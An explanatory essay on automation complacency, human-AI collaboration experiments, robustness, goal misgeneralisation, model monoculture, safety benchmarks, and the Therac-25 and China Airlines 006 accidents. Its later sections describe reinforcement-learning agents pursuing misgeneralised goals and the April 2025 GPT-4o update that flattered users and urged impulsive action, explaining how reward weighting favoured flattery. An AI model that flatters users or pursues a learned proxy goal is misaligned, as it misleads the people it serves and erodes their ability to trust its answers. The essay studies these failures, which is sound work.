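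Experience does not seem to prevent complacency. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found it in both beginners and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua treats inattention as a reasonable choice by the person doing the checking. In his mathematical model, a recruiter sees an AI's signal about a job applicant and works out the probability P that the applicant is good. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. Checking the application thoroughly always leads to the correct decision but takes effort worth C. The recruiter therefore checks only when P is between C and 1 − C.

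Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI leaves the recruiter 88 percent sure, the recruiter checks and makes the right decision. If a better AI leaves the recruiter 92 percent sure, the recruiter accepts its advice and is wrong 8 percent of the time. Errors approach zero again only as the AI becomes nearly perfect.

This suits the recruiter, who saves 0.1 in effort for an expected loss of 0.08. It would suit a patient much less if a busy doctor made the same choice, because the doctor would save the effort and the patient would suffer from any mistake.

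Dell'Acqua tested the idea in a randomised experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and had to select the applicants whose mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right 85 percent of the time, one that was right 75 percent of the time, or no AI. He told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was and let them practise with it. The results cover the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

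| AI the recruiters received | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

The recruiters with the weaker AI spent much longer on each application than those with the better one, and this difference was statistically clear. Their accuracy did not clearly differ. If the two AIs had the same effect on accuracy, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about half the time (p = 0.52). On a ten-point score that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference that was borderline statistically significant.

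The recruiters with the better AI also took about as long as those with no AI. They may have worked at their usual pace rather than become less watchful, while the weaker AI slowed the others down.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters with the better AI would have done best by accepting all its recommendations. They overruled it too often, which is the opposite of complacency. Their accuracy was almost 11 points lower than the AI's, so they must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one in at least that share of cases. Even the recruiters with the perfect AI rejected about 15 percent of its recommendations, although they had been told in the instructions that it was right more than 99 percent of the time.

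Collins also notes that the instructions said the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording may have affected the recruiters as much as the percentages did. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to. This seems right. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust their effort to the machine they are given, but only weak evidence that a worse machine leads to better decisions.

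### Colonoscopy without the AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how well experienced doctors work without AI after they have been using it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that may become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others.

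The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed, so any missed adenomas may have been mostly less dangerous ones.

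If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and looked less actively on the days when none appeared. Lost skill is another possible explanation, but three months is a short time to lose skills built up over an average of nearly 28 years.

A later study in Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They planned the study in advance but did not randomise the order. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent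 with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate was no better after using AI than before.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The range of uncertainty for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, and Pedersen and colleagues did not count the smallest growths, which may be the easiest to miss. By contrast, a much smaller study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies.

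Even if the Polish result is correct, a clinic could benefit overall from using AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If AI raises the rate by 8.1 points when it is on, and introducing it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off, patients benefit on average if it is on for at least 43 percent of colonoscopies. This rough calculation combines results from different hospitals, but it suggests that the risk is greatest in clinics where the AI is often unavailable.

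### When people and AI do better together

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women in Swedish breast screening. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readers, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common, so finding more cancers did not mean missing others. The radiologists may have become less attentive, but if so, the benefits of the AI outweighed the loss.

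The results were different when doctors had to work out a diagnosis from a written case. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and doctors without it scored 74 percent, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors evidently failed to use much of the model's diagnostic ability. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and a newer one could widen the gap if doctors still don't know when to accept its advice.

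*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat that standard when people were better than the AI at the task, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. It also tended to fall short on tasks that involved making decisions, but showed more promise on tasks that involved creating something.

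A later experiment by Ju and Aral (2025), *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work on advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The teams with an AI agent produced 50 percent more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, though the all-human teams made better images. These results fit the more hopeful part of the earlier evidence, but they are better evidence about productivity than about safety, because an advertisement with a poor image harms nobody.

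Collins concludes that people should be taken out of simple prediction tasks when an algorithm does better alone. This is reasonable for a task with a clear right answer and plenty of test cases. It is riskier when a rare mistake could kill somebody, because average accuracy is a poor measure of rare mistakes, and the person may be the only one who could notice a danger that nobody asked the model about.

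### Relying too much and too little

People can go wrong by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as relying on a model beyond what its abilities justify. The paper treats over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling, so a nurse who distrusts an AI model can still over-rely on it by following its advice when there is no time to check. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, as when the recruiters rejected correct recommendations.

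*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw suggestions from two agents and gave a final answer. The teams did better than either the people or the agents alone. They missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7 percent of cases.

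Under-reliance rose to 64.5 percent when one agent agreed with the team's wrong answer, so people can be falsely reassured when a machine agrees with them. These players were skilled and competing to win, and they considered each question together. A tired clerk approving the two-hundredth invoice of the day would probably rely on the machine more.

Some over-reliance has little to do with machines. Shin cites an experiment in which doctors who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays performed about 40 percent worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague.

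### Remedies and their measured effects

There is little evidence that warning people, the simplest remedy, works. The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors who had been trained in using AI.

**Deciding before seeing the advice** has better support. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. Gor and colleagues used the same procedure and found little over-reliance, but they had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so the procedure may not have been the reason. Deciding first also takes time, and people may become reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to.

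Showing uncertainty helps only if the machine's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. In the quiz tournaments, choosing the more confident answer when people and agents disagreed was hardly better than guessing. One agent was 90 percent confident in "Willy Wonka" when the correct answer was Christ. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful, helping people abandon wrong answers 12 percent more often. But an explanation can also make people trust a wrong answer more. Liu and Gao cite research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out.

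**Planted test errors** are mistakes that a supervisor deliberately mixes in with the machine's real answers to see whether people notice them. None of the experiments described here tested planted errors. The closest evidence is the flight simulation, in which people stayed more alert when the routine's reliability kept changing. Planted errors are at least a good way to measure attention. If reviewers catch 30 out of 100, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 20 and 40 percent, and a manager can use that rate as c in the formula e(1 − c). The supervisor must be able to remove every planted error that people miss, since a fake prescription must never reach a patient.

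Bainbridge suggested regular practice without the machine. Operators could run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator. This should help preserve skills, but the Polish doctors were already working without AI on some days, and their detection rate on those days fell. Practice may also need to include feedback on what people missed.

Verifying a tool's output in a separate step can also help when the tool's user is an AI model. Liu and Gao gave language models notes, some of them false, from a program that analyses computer code, and asked the models to look for security flaws. False assurances that the code contained a necessary check lowered the detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposed problem and find that it wasn't there. Telling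 the models to be careful did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the assurances were false, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance.

This suggests that people should check a machine's reassurances more carefully than its alarms. They already have a reason to investigate an alarm, but they may stop looking when the machine reports "no problem found". Requiring a person to confirm every answer is unlikely to be enough, because people can click through approval prompts without reading them.

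### Whether to make the machine worse on purpose

Dell'Acqua concludes that getting the best results from people and AI together may require a lower-quality AI, but his experiment does not justify using one in practice. The weaker AI's advantage in correct decisions could easily have been due to chance, its users took about 60 percent longer than those with the better AI, and the better AI working alone outperformed both groups. He suggests that companies might do better to design AI that keeps people engaged than to choose a worse one.

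Bainbridge considered it a mistake to keep operators alert by making a computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Bainbridge's paper cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, since operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. The flight simulation does not support making a machine less reliable either, because people became complacent when its reliability was constant and less so when it varied.

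A worse machine also depends more on people staying alert. In the invented example, the model that is wrong 5 percent of the time lets fewer errors through when people catch 80 percent of them. When nobody checks, its error rate is the full 5 percent, compared with 2 percent for the better model. Keeping the better model and raising the share of errors that people catch from 30 to 60 percent would reduce the rate to 0.8 percent, lower than in either original arrangement.

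Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. A hospital might therefore prefer a model that shows its dose calculations step by step over a slightly more accurate one that gives only the result. If the clearer model is wrong 3 percent of the time, pharmacists would have to catch more than 53 percent of its errors to improve on the 1.4 percent that get through with the more accurate model. The hospital could test whether they do by planting errors.

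## Robustness, and systems that do the wrong thing under all conditions

A model that did well in tests may make many more mistakes in fog, in a different hospital or with a customer who is trying to trick it. Engineers therefore try to make models robust, so that they keep doing the same job when conditions change. This helps only if the job was the right one.

### Worst-case error

Machine-learning researchers often define robustness by the worst error that a disturbance can cause:

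max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y)

Here x is an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, y is the correct answer, such as "stop", and f is the model. δ is a disturbance to the input, such as a slight change in the brightness of some pixels, and Δ is the set of disturbances that the test allows. L measures how far the model's answer is from y, and "max" means the largest value of this error that any allowed disturbance produces. A model is robust if this largest error stays low for nearly all its inputs.

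In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained image classifiers to keep the average of this number low. If the number is close to zero, no disturbance in Δ will fool the model, but a disturbance outside Δ still might.

Somebody has to choose Δ and L, and decide what counts as the correct answer, y. If Δ allows each pixel to change by 3 percent, the test does not cover snow on the sign. For a chatbot, Δ might include every rewording of a forbidden request but leave out a series of innocent requests that together amount to the same thing. A simple choice for L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but this treats mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign as no worse than mistaking a pine for a spruce.

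The formula suits deliberate attacks better than ordinary changes in conditions. Suppose one in a million of the disturbances in Δ makes a car misread a stop sign. If dirt and shadows produce these disturbances at random, a car that passes 1,000 stop signs a year will misread one about every 1,000 years. An attacker who can search through the disturbances will find a bad one and use it every time. For ordinary changes, the average error under the new conditions usually matters more than the worst error. Researchers use the term out-of-distribution generalisation for the ability to cope with such changes. A model can handle attacks well and ordinary changes badly, or vice versa. For example, it might resist tiny malicious changes to a picture but fail in snow.

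### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one widely used algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year from one year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3 percent, and asked doctors to consider others with fairly high scores.

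The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

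The difference arose because hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include discrimination and poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

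A more robust algorithm would not have solved this problem. If it had predicted costs equally well in every hospital and every year, it would have overlooked the same kinds of patients everywhere. Anyone who tested its predictions against actual costs would have found a low error, because the mistake was choosing cost as the thing to predict.

The doctors did not correct much of the bias either. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of the people who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health 26.9 percent.

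Changing what the algorithm predicted worked much better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer made the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. The study did not measure how many patients suffered because they missed the extra care, so it is stronger evidence of a hazard than of a loss.

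### Skills that carry over to new conditions when the goal does not

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its designers have specified the right one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an AI agent by rewarding it only when it got the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. Then they tested it on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agent still avoided the monsters and obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

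Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent behaved as if its goal were to move right, which had earned the same reward as going to the coin throughout training. They argue that this may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than a clumsy one. Making an agent's skills more robust without fixing its goal could therefore make it less safe.

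In CoinRun, more varied training largely solved the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in both cases the researchers already knew that the coin's position mattered. The designers of a more complicated system may not know which coincidences in the training data it has learned to rely on.

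Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find such coincidences automatically. In one example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose the best possible score in each maze is 1, and the cheese is somewhere else in one maze out of 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 points per maze on average, and ordinary training may not correct such a small loss. The alternative method uses a second program to look for mazes where the mouse's score falls furthest short of the best possible one. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program will choose mazes where the cheese is away from the corner and the mouse may lose the whole point.

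Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an ideal version of this training prevents goal misgeneralisation. The versions they tried reduced it but did not always eliminate it. Like the robustness formula, the method looks for the worst case, but it searches whole situations instead of small changes to a picture. So this kind of robustness training can correct a wrong goal if Δ includes the situations that reveal it. The method also assumes the reward is right in those situations, so it would not have fixed the health algorithm, which had the wrong target everywhere.

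*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies where an agent's goals come from. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Most agents first learned to find one object and then learned to find another. The researchers then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen, and recorded which it went to first. The choices were consistent enough that, after ranking the objects by some of an agent's choices, they could predict which object it would prefer in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

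The agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. An agent in one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, however, chose by colour 89 percent of the time, so the details of the training evidently matter. Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy.

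These were small agents in simple mazes, but developers also train large language models in several stages. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model agents, warns that training on people's feedback may reward answers for looking correct rather than being correct. In a long task, even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many later actions before anyone notices. Checking each step of a model's reasoning helps when somebody can verify the steps separately, as in a mathematical proof. According to the survey, this evidence does not show whether such checks would detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal throughout a long task.

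### The autopilot that hid a growing problem

On 19 February 1985, the autopilot of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles, hid a growing problem in the way Bainbridge had described two years earlier. The *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs the events from the flight recorder.

The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The left engines were now pushing harder than the right ones, which tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it turned the control wheel to the left instead. It could turn the wheel by at most 22.9 degrees.

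| Time | Control wheel | Wings |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | Tilted about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | Tilted about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the limit | Tilted about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | Tilted 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left | Tilted 64° right |

The captain was watching the airspeed fall and did not normally check the position of the wheel. At 10:14:50 he switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled over and fell into cloud, where he could not tell which way up it was. He regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries, and large parts of the tail had broken off.

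The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the captain, who was preoccupied with the engine and did not monitor his instruments properly. It also found that he relied too much on the autopilot, which had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". The procedure in his training manual for an engine failure was to correct with the rudder and switch off the autopilot. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights, both of which continued safely to their destinations.

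The autopilot kept the wings nearly level until 10:13:43, so the position of the wheel gave a much better warning than the angle of the wings. By 10:13:10, the autopilot was using about 87 percent of the correction available to it. An alarm set to sound at 80 percent would have given the captain at least half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit, although he might have been too absorbed in the airspeed to respond. Designers of other systems that compensate for faults can also show operators how much correction the system has left.

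### One model used everywhere

If one model is more robust than its competitors, many organisations may adopt it. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different diagnostic model, and each model independently has a 2 percent chance of failing badly in any year. On average, two hospitals have a failure each year, and their neighbours can take their patients. If all 100 switch to a single better model with a 1 percent annual chance of failing badly, the average falls to one hospital failure a year. But all 100 hospitals now fail at the same time, about once a century, and none has a neighbour that can take its patients.

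Sharing a model can do harm even when nothing dramatic happens. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that employers who screen applicants with the same algorithm can make worse decisions overall than if each used its own, less accurate method. A good applicant wrongly rejected by one employer is less likely to be hired by another if both use the same algorithm.

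A shared model's mistakes may also be hard to notice. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. The model warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez describes a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Each doctor saw only one patient's alerts at a time, so the pattern was not obvious to any of them.

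Researchers have begun to measure how often language models make the same mistakes. If the errors of N forecasters all have a correlation of ρ with each other, the group is worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model, so ten of them are worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A group of ten was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one agent alone, though this difference is within the margin of error.

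Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Part of that correlation is unavoidable because the study measured error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Two forecasters who both give a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads will make identical errors on every toss, even if they reached their forecasts independently. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

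*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point more generally. It finds that estimates of excess agreement between models can almost disappear, depending on which models and questions researchers include and how much agreement they expect by chance. If a hospital's two models miss the same cases because those cases are hard for any model, buying the second model from another company will not help. But those patients are unprotected whatever the reason, so the hospital should still count how often both models fail on the same case.

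A system can also combine language models with other kinds of software. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system that includes 21 AI agents for constructing portfolios. It warns that running all the system's agents on one model could turn apparent variety into "a single hidden bet", and recommends using several models alongside conventional programs whose calculations do not depend on any of them.

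### What robustness contributes

Robustness makes a system safer when the system already has the right target and people need it to work in difficult conditions. Suppose a car's automatic brakes fail to respond to 1 percent of pedestrians in daylight and 20 percent on rainy nights. If 700 pedestrians step out in daylight and 300 on rainy nights, the brakes will fail 7 times in daylight and 60 times on rainy nights. Reducing the rainy-night failure rate to 5 percent would cut the total from 67 to 22, even with no improvement in daylight.

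A lack of robustness can also cause harm on a large scale. Kroll and colleagues describe how badly formatted updates to a popular security program made computers around the world stop working until somebody restarted them, which disrupted transport, financial markets and other infrastructure. No attacker was needed, since the bad data came in a routine update. A more robust program would have rejected the data and continued with the previous version. The harm spread widely because many organisations used the same program.

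### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Developers often report robustness and other safety-related qualities as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that, across dozens of AI models, scores on many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with both general capability and the amount of computing power used in training. A company could therefore present a more capable model as safer without having done anything specific to make it safer.

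A safety benchmark can correlate highly with general capability and still be relevant to safety. A model that sees better will miss fewer pedestrians, and fewer people may die as a result. But a buyer who already knows how capable a model is learns little more from the benchmark. If the correlation is 0.9, for example, general capability statistically accounts for 81 percent of the variation in safety scores between models.

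*Safetywashing* proposes that AI safety research should focus on goals that researchers can empirically separate from general improvements in capability. This is a sensible way to allocate research money, because companies already have commercial reasons to improve capability. It is less useful for deciding whether a product is safe. If a car avoids a pedestrian because its general vision improved, the pedestrian benefits just as much as if the improvement had come from research specific to safety.

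Kroll and colleagues object that a model's scores reveal little about its effects in use. That objection would apply even to a benchmark uncorrelated with capability. The health algorithm would have scored well on a test of predicting costs, and only a comparison with patients' actual health revealed the problem.

Some tests seem to measure something other than capability. In Shin's radiology experiment, for example, GPT-5 seemed no better than the much less capable GPT-4o at mentioning dangers outside the request, while Claude Opus 4.8 usually mentioned them. Developers could look for more such tests by checking whether safety scores differ between models with similar general capability.

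## Usability, and why ease of use can remove a safeguard

Usability tests measure a product against its users' goals: whether they complete a task (effectiveness), how much time and effort it takes (efficiency), and how much they like the product (satisfaction). A phone that lets a driver send a message in two taps does well on all three, although the message may distract the driver from a pedestrian. The tests can also leave out the user's long-term interest, since somebody who can't sleep may be delighted with an app that reorders sleeping pills in one tap.

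Designers could define the user's goal more broadly. A radiotherapy technician wants to help the patient, so an overdose would count as a failure of effectiveness. But an ordinary usability test would be unlikely to reveal this failure. If a shortcut causes one overdose in 10,000 treatments, a test with 50 treatments has about a 0.5 percent chance of including one, while testers will see the time it saves in every treatment.

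### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how it gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made from the same electron beam. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much current, because a filter absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the filter into place for X-rays and moved magnets that spread the beam into place for electrons. The hazard was that the beam could run at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position.

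An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, which one programmer had written over several years. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors and excluded any that remained. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

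Operators set some of the treatment values by hand beside the patient, then typed the prescription at a console outside the room. The computer allowed treatment only if the two sets matched. Operators complained that the typing took too long, so before delivering the first machine AECL let them copy the values by pressing the return key. This saved time but removed a check, because comparing a value with a copy of itself can't reveal a mistake.

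A second shortcut let the operator press "P" to proceed after a fault that the software classed as minor, up to five times, without re-entering anything. These faults were very common, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 on some days. Many of the messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain.

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other values. The screen showed the values as verified and the beam as ready. But the software had treated the prescription as complete when the cursor first reached the bottom of the form. It then spent about eight seconds setting magnets and did not detect a correction made in that time. The turntable moved to the electron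 position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

When the operator started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The beam had overwhelmed the sensors, so the machine displayed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed "P", as she usually did. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

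AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, with the same result. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce the malfunction. They found that it happened only when the operator edited the prescription quickly, so skilled operators were the most likely to trigger it.

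The table gives later estimates of the doses. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000 rads, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 rads | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November |
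| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Needed surgery; minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 rads | Paralysed; died five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 rads | Died three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 rads | Died in April from complications related to the overdose |

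A different programming error caused the last accident. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through part of the program, and the software then skipped its check of the turntable. The operator happened to press a button at that moment.

AECL's confidence made the accidents harder to recognise. After the Hamilton accident, it blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It modified the machines and claimed that this had made them safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. The physicist at Yakima later cited that claim as one reason the staff had not suspected an overdose in December.

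### How much the interface contributed

Leveson and Turner call the interface "really a side issue", and evidence from the Therac-20 strongly supports their view. The Therac-20 contained the same programming error that caused the Tyler overdoses. Students at the University of Chicago sometimes triggered the error several times a week by editing in unusual ways, but they only blew fuses, because the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off. The Therac-25's interface would probably have been just as harmless with those circuits.

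Without them, ease of use made overdoses more likely and sometimes larger. Quick editing let the Tyler operator finish her correction within eight seconds. Pressing "P" exposed patients to the beam again in at least three of the six accidents. At Yakima in 1987, each attempt delivered an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so pressing "P" once doubled the dose.

Poor usability also contributed. "Malfunction 54" meant that the dose had been either too high or too low. If the screen had shown this, with an instruction to check the patient, the operator might not have pressed "P". The hospital would also have had a reason to suspect an overdose in March, which might have saved the second patient.

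Operators were interrupted so often that they almost needed a quick way to continue, but having one made the interruptions easy to ignore. If a clinic had 40 interruptions every working day, its operators would press "P" about 10,000 times a year, nearly always without harm. The Tyler operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

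After the Hamilton accident, Canadian regulators asked AECL to remove the option to proceed after dose-rate faults. The company instead reduced the number of attempts from five to three. After the Tyler accidents, it told hospitals to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape over the contacts, so that operators had to retype the whole prescription after a mistake. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that AECL's letter did not explain the danger and implied that the inconvenience mattered more than disabling the key.

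The final repairs, which AECL set out in July 1987, made the machine harder to use in some ways and easier in others. Operators had to re-enter everything after any dose-related interruption, but they also got error messages they could understand. Most importantly, AECL added hardware that could stop the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software or the operator did.

### A chatbot that people liked too much

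Satisfaction can also be a poor guide to safety when the user is the person at risk. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

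Developers train chatbots partly by rating their answers and making highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added ratings based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main rating signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks count for 20 percent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.66. If they count for 50 percent, the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The flattering answer wins whenever clicks count for more than 40 percent, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery.

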